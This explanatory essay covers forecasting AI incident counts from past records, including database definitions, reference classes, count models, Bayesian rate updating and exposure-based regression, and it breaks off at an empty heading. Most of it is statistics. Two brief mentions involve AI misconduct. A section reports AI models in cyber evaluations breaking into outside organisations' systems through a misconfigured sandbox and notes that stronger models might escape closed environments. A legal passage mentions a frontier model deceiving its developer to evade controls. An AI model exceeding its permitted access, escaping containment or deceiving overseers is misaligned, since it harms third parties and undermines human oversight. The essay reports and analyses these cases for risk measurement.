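# Forecasting AI incidents from past records while capabilities and deployment are changing

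## AI incident records, reference classes and why a changing process matters

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm, such as a robotaxi driving into a flooded road or a scammer phoning a mother in her daughter's cloned voice. Public databases have collected such events since about 2020. Insurers, regulators and developers have reason to use these records to forecast how many incidents will happen next year, how many will be of a given kind, and how bad the worst will be. Forecasters in most fields answer such questions by looking at how often the event happened before. Past rates are a less reliable guide for AI because the process behind the record keeps changing. Systems become more capable, more people use them, developers add safeguards, and journalists and database editors change what they look for.

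The most quoted annual counts of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database, an open archive with human editors. Most readers see them in the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, which implies 149 for 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported 362 for 2025.

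At the end of 2025, simple arithmetic on the same three annual counts could produce four different forecasts of AI incidents in 2026. Repeating the 2025 count gives 362, while averaging the three years gives 248. Assuming the same increase as from 2024 to 2025 gives 491, and assuming the same percentage growth gives about 562. The highest forecast is more than twice the lowest.

Incident counts can also change after they are published. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023. A year later the count for 2023 was 149, because editors had kept finding and adding older incidents. Statisticians call the state of a record on a given date its data vintage, and mixing vintages can mislead. The series 149, 233, 362 combines a revised count for 2023 with first-published counts for the next two years, and its growth looks steady at 56% and then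 55%. Using only first-published counts (123, 233, 362), growth was 89% and then 55%.

Incidents from the later years are also still being added. The 2026 edition repeats 233 for 2024, but the *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists seven more events from 2024 among that quarter's 108 new entries. At least 37 of the 148 entries in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) are dated 2025, so the count of 362 for that year is already too low.

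### Two public records and what they count

The AI Incident Database launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what enters. Their public guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors do not try to settle whether each allegation is true.

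An editor checks whether a submission describes a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, the editors use a but-for test, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For near misses, they look for something outside the system that prevented the harm. A robot that flails until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The editors exclude benchmark failures, ordinary outages, and false chatbot answers that nobody relied on.

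Incident counts also depend on what is recorded as one incident. Several news reports about the same event share one entry, and a later lawsuit over it is normally added to that entry as another report. A coordinated campaign may have a single entry, or it may also have separate entries for parts that merit their own record. Incidents therefore vary a good deal in size. Waymo cars passing stopped school buses at least 19 times count as one incident, and so do Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users. Two sets of fake airport videos from the same Kosovo election, one supporting a politician and the other opposing him, count as two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's unsolved questions whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many, and how to count a harm that one model spreads over many people.

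The other main record is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software collects its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". A small language model and then a larger one sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else. The models then sort the individual articles, and each event takes the label given to most of its articles. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges duplicates.

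The OECD uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database would count many hazards as near-harm incidents, so based on definitions alone, the OECD should count fewer incidents.

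The OECD monitor is far larger than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 per month. The AI Incident Database had 362 for all of 2025. By December 2026 the OECD monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards, while the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database in late September was number 1697. Most of the gap must come from how the two collect incidents. An automated reader of news in many languages takes in far more than a few editors who check each case and who, as Stanford HAI notes, see mostly English-language and high-profile stories.

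Double counting probably explains some of the gap. The OECD pipeline attaches new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later coverage will probably become a separate event. A story that stays in the news for months could therefore appear several times. The methodology page also gives the daily yield as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
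|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Sources | Submitted and researched reports, court and regulatory documents | News articles from Event Registry |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Separate category, "hazards" |
| Recent level | 362 in 2025 | 435 in January 2026 |

Legal definitions are even narrower. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of infrastructure. California's SB 53 also covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A forecast of "AI incidents in 2027" cannot be judged right or wrong until the forecaster specifies whose definition of an incident applies and the date of the count.

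### Forecasting from a reference class

Counting past cases is an old idea, but its deliberate use to correct intuitive forecasts owes most to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979) they observed that people forecasting a project focus on its plan, its staff and the obstacles they can imagine, and neglect how similar projects turned out. They proposed that the forecaster first choose a class of similar past cases, then look at the spread of outcomes in it, and only then make an intuitive estimate. The forecaster then moves that estimate toward the class average, and moves it further the less predictable the outcome is. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the frequency of an event within it is the base rate.

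Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned this into a planning method. One of its first uses was for a tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and added about 25% for contingencies, which brought the total to roughly £320 million. Reviewers looked instead at past rail projects. Half of those had overrun their budgets by 40% or more, and one in five had overrun by more than 57%. Applying these overruns to the base estimate, the reviewers found that the tram line would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They didn't have to predict which specific problems would cause delays, because the past overruns already included the effects of unexpected problems.

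The method works to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones in whatever drives the outcome. That resemblance is reasonable to assume for rail lines, because the ground, the contractors and the politics of a tram project do not change radically in fifteen years.

### One event, many classes

Even when the process isn't changing, forecasters face the reference class problem, which philosophers have discussed since the nineteenth century. Roughly, as Alan Hájek describes it in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the same event can be classified in different ways, and its probability may depend on the classification. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with fifty-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners. Those groups die at different rates, and the statistics alone don't determine which rate applies to him. Hájek argues that the problem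 affects every main interpretation of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating probability *given a class* as the basic notion, which removes the paradox but still leaves forecasters to choose what to condition on.

Take an incident from 2026. In May, Meta's AI support bot reportedly let attackers take over high-profile Instagram accounts. How likely is something similar at another large company next year? Several classes offer themselves:

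- All AI incidents in the database. This is the largest class, and most of it consists of fake videos and scams that have nothing to do with support desks.
- Incidents with AI agents and cybersecurity. Atherton put 11 of the 148 new entries for May to July 2026 in this group, which would make 44 a year at an unchanged pace.
- Account takeovers through customer support, whether the attacker fooled a person or a machine. The record is long, but most of the victims of the deception were human.
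- Companies that let a language model change account credentials without a human check. This is surely the most relevant class, and it has existed for so short a time that it contains hardly any cases.

Each class gives a different frequency. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike and leaves fewer of them to count.

A changing process makes it harder to choose a reference class, because the date of a case becomes one of the properties that matter. An incident with a 2022 chatbot and an incident with its 2026 successor may have little in common beyond the product name, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating the two as the same system. Using only the past year's incidents keeps the class relevant but small, while going back five years fills it with systems that nobody runs any more. This trade-off was much weaker for Flyvbjerg's rail projects.

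### Rates, clusters and breaks

The standard model for counting events is the Poisson process. Events occur independently of one another at some rate, which is the expected number per unit of time. If the rate is λ per year and stays put, the probability of exactly *k* events in a year is

P(N = k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

In this model the variance of the count equals its mean. With λ = 362, the standard deviation is the square root of 362, or about 19, and the count would fall between roughly 325 and 400 in 95 years out of 100. Under this model, a jump from 233 to 362 is much too large to be due to chance.

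AI incidents are unlikely to be independent, however. One election can bring a dozen fake videos in a month, and one new image tool can reach hundreds of schools. Editors also create clusters. The May to July 2026 batch contains about fifteen entries about Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports around an election there and worked backward through the local press. Atherton adds that such clusters don't measure how often harms occurred. Both kinds of clustering produce overdispersion, meaning more variation than a Poisson process would show. A common replacement, the negative binomial distribution, has variance λ + λ²/*r*, where a smaller *r* means heavier clustering. With λ = 362 and an invented *r* of 10, the standard deviation rises from 19 to about 116, which makes a jump of 129 unremarkable.

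A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time. Every calculation in the last two paragraphs assumed this. A nonstationary process can still be predictable. If the rate climbs smoothly, for example, the expected count for a year is the rate added up over that year. A forecaster who knows how the rate will change can predict almost as well as if it were constant, but learning how it will change is the main difficulty.

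A structural break is a sudden change after which a model fitted to earlier data no longer applies. The change can be in the world, as when a company releases a powerful tool to everyone overnight, or in how incidents are recorded. In November 2024, the OECD monitor switched to language models from an older machine-learning classifier, which the OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes as trained on fewer than 2,000 example sentences. The older classifier used a looser definition of incident that included potential harm and departures from expected performance. The OECD has been relabelling the older entries by the new method, but until it finishes, a trend fitted to the monitor's monthly totals may mix counts from both methods.

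### Three factors behind every count

Much of the argument about AI incident forecasts becomes easier to follow with one identity:

**expected recorded count = exposure × hazard rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The hazard rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident enters the record. Aviation shows why separating these quantities is useful. To explain its purpose, the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The raw number of deaths would show this improvement less clearly because people now fly much more.

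Nobody has figures for all three of AI's total use, its incident rate and the share of incidents that get recorded, so this example uses invented numbers. In year 1, people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot, 20 per million end in an incident, and half of those incidents reach the database, which gains 100 entries. In year 2, it gains 150.

| | Exposure (millions) | Hazard rate (per million) | Reporting probability | Incidents that happened | Incidents recorded |
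|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
| Year 2: more use | 15 | 20 | 0.50 | 300 | 150 |
| Year 2: more dangerous system | 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 300 | 150 |
| Year 2: better reporting | 10 | 20 | 0.75 | 200 | 150 |
| Year 2: safer, busier and better reported | 20 | 10 | 0.75 | 200 | 150 |

All four versions of year 2 look identical in the database. In the last version, each conversation is half as dangerous as before, but the count still rises by 50%.

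The three versions lead to different forecasts for year 3. If growing use drove the rise and use grows by another 50%, the record gains 225 entries. If increased reporting drove it, the count cannot grow that much, because the reporting probability cannot exceed 1. With use and hazard unchanged, the expected count is at most 200. If the system became more dangerous, the year 3 count depends on what its developer does next, and the old counts are little help in predicting that. A forecaster who extrapolates the total implicitly makes assumptions about all three factors.

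Robotaxi miles and chatbot conversations have no common unit, so the identity applies to each kind of system separately, and the total count is the sum across kinds. A change in the mix of systems can then change the overall apparent hazard rate even if each system stays equally safe. The reporting probability also depends on when the count is taken. When Stanford HAI first published 123 incidents for 2023, the database held at most 83% of the 2023 events it would hold twelve months later. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and explain which incidents the records miss. Whether the rise in recorded incidents since 2023 reflects more real harm is a separate dispute.

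Forecasters have dealt with a changing process in different ways. Some start from the most recent base rate and depart from it only on good evidence. Others model the hazard rate per unit of exposure and let it depend on covariates, measured quantities such as model capability. Climate scientists, who have the same problem with heatwaves and floods, fit distributions of extremes that shift as the planet warms. Attribution researchers compare an event's probability in the actual world with its probability in a world without the change in question. Other forecasters rely less on the incident record and build their estimates from the steps by which a system could cause harm, using tests to quantify each step.

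## The case for starting from the recent base rate

The simplest way to forecast AI incidents is to assume they will keep happening at about their recent rate. People who favour this approach know that the underlying process is changing, but they argue that three or four annual counts are too few to measure the change well enough to use it. Adding a growth rate or an effect of model capability means estimating more quantities from the same few counts, and the errors in those estimates carry into the forecast. So they start from the recent rate and move away from it only when they can name a cause and say roughly how large its effect is.

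### How simple forecasts have performed

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works. The simple method did about as well or better in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. In one study of 15 weekly economic indicators, such as production and unemployment claims, the most accurate method was the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value. Its errors were half those of the most complex method.

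This evidence should be discounted somewhat because Green and Armstrong have long campaigned for simple methods, classified the studies themselves, and call their estimate crude. The advantage of simple methods also shrank across the M-Competitions, a series of contests in which forecasters worked on the same sets of mostly economic and business data. Simple methods cut errors by 34% in the first contest and by barely 1% in the third. Green and Armstrong suggest that by then many contestants had learnt to enter simple methods.

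Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, turned the preference into a rule that forecasters should be conservative. By this they mean staying consistent with everything known about the situation, which usually means forecasting less change. They advise using the longest series of data that is still relevant, because forecasters can get the answer they want by choosing the starting year. In one fertility study, births were forecast to rise based on five years of data but to fall based on thirty. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend damping, or projecting only part of a trend into the future, which cut errors by an average of 12% across eight papers. They want evidence that this time is different before anyone discards the old data, and they point to the investors who believed it was in every bubble from Dutch tulips to dot-com shares.

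The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, found something similar in people. An earlier study by his group had relied on forecasters ticking a box to say they had used a comparison class, another name for a reference class. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2022) instead used a program trained to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch was in 2017. Forecasters who reasoned more like the second tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in four years of an earlier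 one, so the habit accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the 2019 tournament and 10% in the earlier one.

Those correlations are modest, and they don't prove that looking up base rates caused the accuracy. The questions were also well suited to base rates. In the 2019 tournament they stayed open for 97 days on average, and only 4% were about technology. Much less can change in three months of diplomacy than in a year of AI deployment. Karvetski and colleagues accept that insight into an unusual case will sometimes give a better forecast than a crude comparison class.

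Deaths in armed conflict are a closer parallel to AI incidents, because most places have none in most months and those that occur come in bursts. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) ran a contest to forecast them, with entries from 13 institutions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes one of the contest's benchmarks, conflictology, whose country version uses the death counts of the past 12 months as the forecast distribution for each coming month. If 3 of the 12 months had no deaths, the forecast gives a 25% chance of no deaths. In February 2025, with the contest still running, PRIO reported that conflictology led the rankings both for countries and for smaller areas.

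The final result for small areas was less favorable. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes an ensemble of decision trees that ranked first among the contributed models at that level. In tests on six earlier years, its main version had a lower error than every benchmark in every year, but its margin over the best benchmark ranged from about 10% in 2018 to under half a percent in 2021 and 2022. Its developers also had monthly data back to 1990, with about 100 predictors, for every cell of a map grid, and no comparable dataset exists for AI incidents.

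Another benchmark in the same tests took each cell's death count from the last observed month as its expected value and drew a Poisson distribution around it. In 2023 its error was more than forty times that of a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. The last observed month can be extreme, and a Poisson distribution centered on a high count gives little chance of a quiet month next. A recent base rate therefore needs a window longer than one month and a distribution wide enough to reflect how much deaths vary from month to month.

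### Updating a rate with new events

Forecasters usually estimate a rate and its spread by starting with a distribution over possible rates and updating it with the record. Let λ be the unknown number of incidents per unit of exposure. Before looking at the data, the forecaster describes λ with a Gamma distribution. The Gamma is flexible, takes only positive values, and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/*b*, and using it as a prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure.

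Suppose the record then contains *n* incidents in exposure *E*. If incidents follow a Poisson process, the updated distribution is also a Gamma, and the update is just addition:

Gamma(*a*, *b*) → Gamma(*a* + *n*, *b* + *E*)

The new mean, (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *E*), is a weighted average of the prior rate *a*/*b* and the observed rate *n*/*E*, with weights proportional to *b* and *E*. It stays close to the prior rate when the record is short and moves toward the observed rate as the record grows. Kahneman and Tversky's advice to move an intuitive estimate toward the class average also produces a weighted average of the two.

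To forecast the number of incidents in a future exposure *F*, the forecaster averages the Poisson distribution over all the values λ might have. The result is a negative binomial distribution with

mean μ = *F*(*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *E*)

variance = μ + μ²/(*a* + *n*)

This is the negative binomial from the previous section with *r* = *a* + *n*, but the extra variance now comes from uncertainty about the rate instead of clustering. The extra term is large with 3 past incidents, but with 300 it matters only for forecasts of similarly large counts. Clustering, if present, adds more variance.

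### Records with no incidents

Many of the most feared kinds of AI incident have never happened, or not within the reference class. The observed rate is then zero, which is a poor forecast for a system that has run for a month. The record still limits how high the rate can be. If the true rate is λ, the probability of no incidents in exposure *E* is e^(−λ*E*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

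e^(−λ*E*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*E* ≈ 3/*E*

A chatbot with no incidents in 100,000 conversations could still have an incident rate of up to 3 per 100,000 at this level of confidence. Lowering that bound to one per million would take 3 million conversations without an incident.

The bound holds only if someone would have noticed any incident and all the exposure is relevant. If the chance of noticing an incident is only one half, the effective exposure halves and the bound doubles to 6/*E*. If half of the conversations were also with an older model that no longer resembles the current one, the bound doubles again.

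The upper bound should not be used as a forecast either, and with no events the forecast depends heavily on the prior. Two common "neutral" priors both set *b* to zero, one with *a* = 1 and the other, the Jeffreys prior, with *a* = 0.5. After a record with no incidents, *a* = 1 gives a 50% chance of at least one incident in the next equal stretch of exposure, while the Jeffreys prior gives 29%. The record contains no incidents that could help choose between them, so it is better to take *a* and *b* from a related reference class that has had some.

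### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Public AI records seldom include a measured exposure. One exception is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July 2026, after a related incident at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, each one attempt at a hacking exercise, in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, over six runs, in which a model had got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation. A configuration error had left test machines connected to the internet when the company believed they were sealed off.

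Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more incidents would have had a 2.5% chance of happening, which corresponds to 0.62 expected incidents in 141,006 runs. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would have had a 2.5% chance, which corresponds to 8.77 expected incidents. The upper limit is fourteen times the lower, even though the number of runs is large, because the precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of events.

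The Gamma calculation gives much the same answer. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the updated distribution is Gamma(3.5, 141,006), with a mean of 2.5 incidents per 100,000 runs. For the next 100,000 runs of the same kind, the negative binomial distribution gives a 15% chance of no incidents and a 95% chance of six or fewer. A forecaster with a stronger prior might have expected one incident per 100,000 runs and given that expectation as much weight as 100,000 observed runs. After the review, this forecaster's estimate would be (1 + 3)/(100,000 + 141,006), or about 1.7 per 100,000.

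Counting runs instead of incidents would give six events and a rate of 4.3, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3. This doubles the rate and makes it look more precise than it should, because the top of the interval is now only about six times the bottom. The calculation assumes that events are independent, but the four runs that hit one organisation were attempts at the same exercise. Once one of them could go wrong in this way, the others probably could too, so they add little information about how often a new exercise will lead to a break-in.

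The three incidents are also not fully independent, since they all required the same configuration error. One could reasonably count them as a single failure that occurred three times. The useful measure of exposure would then be the number of test environments engineers had set up, and the number of runs would mostly determine how quickly a faulty environment caused trouble.

The interval of 0.4 to 6.2 understates the uncertainty about future tests because it covers only chance variation around one fixed rate, and the rate has very likely moved. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and began to tighten its controls. If the tighter controls work, the old rate is much too high. But more capable models may find ways out of a properly closed environment, in which case the old rate could be too low.

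The figure also pools runs from different models. Each of the three incidents involved a different model, and the company did not say how many runs each contributed. A model's single incident implies a rate of 1 per 100,000 if the model accounted for 100,000 runs, but 20 per 100,000 if it accounted for 5,000. A forecast for the next model depends on which rate is closer to the truth, and the pooled figure isn't enough to tell. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally come with the public versions, so the rate is weak evidence of how often incidents occur in ordinary customers' use.

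A supporter of base rates can accept all of this and still find the calculation useful. Before the review, an outsider could have argued for one incident per thousand runs or one per ten million. Both rates are now hard to defend for that set of tests, unless the reviewers missed a great many incidents.

### The problem of lag

The main objection to recent base rates is that they lag when incidents are rising. The AI Incident Database counts for 2023 to 2025 were 149, 233 and 362. The forecasts for 2026 based on these counts were 248 using the three-year mean, 362 using the last value and about 562 assuming constant percentage growth. The three-year mean therefore implies almost a third fewer incidents than in 2025.

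An average of past years lags behind a rising count. If the count rises by *g* a year, the mean of the last *k* years falls short of next year's count by *g*(*k* + 1)/2. The series rose by about 107 a year, so if that rise continued, a three-year mean would fall about 214 short and the latest year's count would fall about 107 short.

The 2025 count provides one small test of these forecasting methods. At the end of 2024, the mean of the two most recent annual counts was 191 and the last count was 233. The 2025 count was 362, close to the 364 predicted by growth at a constant rate. However, the match is partly due to mixing data vintages. The 362 is a first-published count, and the growth rate between the previous two first-published counts, 123 and 233, would have given 441.

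Defenders of the base rate reply that the growth forecast of 562 is much more uncertain than the last-value forecast of 362. The growth forecast squares the last count and divides by the one before, so it magnifies chance variation in both. If the counts are Poisson, this variation gives the last-value forecast a standard deviation of about 19 and the growth forecast one of about 70. With the heavy clustering assumed in the previous section (*r* = 10), the figures are about 116 and roughly 400. The extra variance is worth accepting only if the growth is real and likely to continue. Some hydrologists defend stationary flood models on similar grounds.

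Damping the trend is a compromise between ignoring it and projecting it in full. The count rose by 129 from 2024 to 2025. A forecaster who projects half of that rise for 2026, a quarter for 2027 and so on gets about 427, then 459, and never goes above 491. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, tested this kind of method on 998 monthly series from the third M-Competition. On series with a clear trend, only the damped trend and ARIMA, a family of models whose form is chosen to suit the data, beat the no-change forecast. Methods that ignored the trend or projected it in full did worse. The paper concluded that strict conservatism can greatly reduce accuracy when a trend is persistent, and that forecasters should look at the series before choosing a method. However, each series in the study had at least 126 observations, enough to make looking worthwhile, while the comparison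 above uses only three annual incident counts.

The conservative rule allows for a trend in some cases. Armstrong and colleagues say that damping is not conservative when strong, well-understood causes keep pushing a series in one direction, as with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computer performance. They also mention the arrival of a substantially improved product. Both descriptions fit AI rather well. But the causes behind AI incidents work in opposite directions, since wider use raises the count while better safeguards lower it. When a trend conflicts with the known causes, Armstrong and colleagues recommend ignoring the trend altogether. Two people following the same rule can therefore make different forecasts for 2026 because they disagree about which causes are stronger.

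In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues say that the UN climate panel's forecasts of dangerous warming broke 72 of 89 relevant forecasting principles, and they call the panel's methods invalid. The planet has kept warming since then. Physicists knew a good deal about the cause of the trend, and favoring forecasts of little change would have been a mistake.

### Shorter windows, discounting and narrower classes

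Shortening the window reduces the base rate's lag but makes the estimate less precise. If each year's count has variance *V*, the mean of *k* independent years has variance *V*/*k*, so a single year's count has three times the variance of a three-year mean. Whether a shorter window is better depends on how fast the rate is changing. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in estimating next year's expected count when yearly counts have a standard deviation of 116, as under the heavy clustering above.

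| Years in the window | No growth | Growth of 20 a year | Growth of 107 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 118 | 158 |
| 2 | 82 | 87 | 180 |
| 3 | 67 | 78 | 224 |
| 5 | 52 | 79 | 325 |

With no growth, the longest window forecasts best. With growth of 20 a year, windows of three and five years do about equally well. If the count is rising by 107 a year, the latest year alone forecasts best, despite its noise. But a forecaster needs to know the growth to choose the window, and the reason for using a base rate was to avoid estimating the growth. Where there is enough history, past data can help with the choice. Two entries in the Oslo contest chose the number of past months separately for each country by checking which number had forecast best.

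The forecaster can also discount old years rather than drop them. With a discount factor of one half, last year counts fully, the year before counts half and the year before that a quarter. The forecast from 149, 233 and 362 is then 295. Its variance equals that of a mean of about 2.3 years, so it is less precise than the three-year mean but has a smaller lag. Green and Armstrong recommend exponential smoothing, which works this way, as a compromise between using more data and using recent data.

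In the Gamma calculation, discounting means multiplying *a* and *b* by the factor before adding new data. It also lets a forecaster account for the possibility that old evidence no longer applies. If a forecaster gives Anthropic's review half weight because the tests have since changed, the record becomes 1.5 incidents in 70,503 runs. With the Jeffreys prior, the mean rises only from 2.5 to 2.8 per 100,000, but the 95% interval widens from 0.6–5.7 to 0.3–7.9. The right discount is a matter of judgement, but it is explicit, so others can dispute it.

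No choice of window or discount can remove the lag completely. A weighted average of past counts cannot exceed the highest of them, so every such forecast for 2026 from this series is 362 or less. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* notes the same limitation in an entry that forecast from each country's recent values and so, by definition, could not predict a change in trend.

Narrower reference classes are another way to address the problem. Part of the rise in the total may come from a few new kinds of incident, while older kinds stay level. A forecaster who separates them can use a long window for the stable classes and a short one for the new ones. But splitting the record leaves fewer events in each part, and the relative error of a Poisson count is about 1/√*n*. That is 8% for the 148 entries that Atherton added between May and July 2026, and 30% for the 11 of them that involved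 AI agents and cybersecurity. Those 11 imply an annual pace of 44, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 79 before allowing for clustering or growth. Green and Armstrong generally favour breaking a problem into parts, but they make an exception for parts with few data. The newest classes of AI incident, where lag causes the largest errors, also have the fewest cases.

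## The case for modelling incident rates with exposure and covariates

A base rate lags because it leaves out the factors that drive the incident count. Forecasters can measure some of these factors and let the rate depend on them. Robotaxis are the clearest case, because Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 16 driverless Waymo crashes in 2023 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. But driverless miles rose from about 9 million to about 40 million, so the crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

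Repeating the 2023 count would have given a forecast of 16 crashes for 2024, which is too low by a factor of three. Multiplying the 2023 rate by the 40 million miles driven in 2024 gives 70, which is about 50% too high. The rate-based forecast is closer, but it requires a prediction of the next year's mileage. A still closer forecast would have had to anticipate the lower rate in 2024. That rate was 0.67 times the 2023 rate, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.38 to 1.19, so chance alone could explain the drop.

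### Regression with an exposure offset

The simplest model of this kind is Poisson regression. If μ is the expected count, *E* the exposure and *x* a covariate, then

log μ = log *E* + α + β*x*

Without the β*x* term, this is the constant-rate model of the previous section, with a rate of e^α per unit of exposure. The covariate multiplies that rate by e^(β*x*). Suppose *x* is 0 in the months before a developer adds a safeguard and 1 afterwards. If β is −0.7, the rate is about half as high after the safeguard is added, because e^(−0.7) is 0.50. Fitting the model means finding the α and β that make the observed counts most probable.

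The term log *E* is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling use doubles expected incidents if nothing else changes. This assumption can be wrong, for example, if early users of a chatbot are more likely to test its limits than later users, who mostly want help with tasks such as email. A forecaster with enough data can estimate the coefficient instead. A value of 0.8 would mean that doubling use raises expected incidents by only 74%.

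Reporting enters the model the same way, as an extra term for the log of the reporting probability. If that probability is unknown but constant, it changes only α and does not bias β. If reporting improves while *x* rises, the estimate of β includes part of the effect of better reporting. A change in reporting rules is easier to handle when its date is known. In June 2025 the US road safety regulator raised the damage threshold for its mandatory reports of automated-vehicle crashes. Adding a variable that switches from 0 to 1 on that date keeps the drop in reports of minor crashes from being mistaken for safer driving.

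If counts are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, a negative binomial with clustering parameter *r* can replace the Poisson without changing the equation for the mean. A cruder option, quasi-Poisson, estimates the ratio φ of the actual variance to the Poisson variance and multiplies the standard errors by √φ.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, fitted a negative binomial model to 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, the researchers used GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software projects they like, as a proxy for exposure. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months, and used Google searches for "deepfake" as a covariate for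 media attention. Their dispersion setting corresponds to an *r* of about 0.67, so a month with 10 expected incidents has a standard deviation of about 13, compared with 3 for a Poisson process. After these adjustments, the incident series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged.

Neither adjustment is very reliable. Stars reflect programmers' interest and miss the phone apps that most people would use. The search covariate has a worse problem. A wave of real deepfake fraud also makes people search for "deepfake", so adjusting for searches can remove part of the increase the model is supposed to find. Abraham and colleagues therefore describe their output as reporting relative to tool availability, not risk per use.

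### Hazard models for repeated events

If the record gives the date of each incident and the system involved, there is no need to add incidents up by month or year. The usual model for such data is the Cox model:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(βx(t))

Here h(t|x) is the hazard rate at time *t* for a system with covariate *x*, and h₀(t) is a baseline that all systems share. The covariate can change over time, as with a chatbot's model version or whether a filter is on. Medical statisticians first used the model for events that happen once, such as death. With repeated events, a system stays in the comparison after each incident.

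To estimate β, the method looks at each incident and asks which of the systems then running was most likely to have it. The probability that it was system *i* is

exp(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ)

where the sum runs over all systems in use at that moment. The baseline h₀(t) has cancelled out. That is attractive for AI incidents, because anything that affects all systems equally cancels too, including a month when every newspaper is looking for chatbot stories. The price is that the model can estimate how much riskier an unfiltered chatbot is than a filtered one without giving any idea of next year's baseline. A forecaster has to supply both the future h₀(t) and the future values of *x*.

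Some systems have more incidents than others for reasons that nobody measured. Statisticians represent this with a frailty, a factor *u* that multiplies a system's hazard and averages 1 across systems. If frailties follow a Gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial. Repeated events make it possible to estimate how much frailties vary, because a system with a high frailty keeps having incidents.

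### What the disengagement records show

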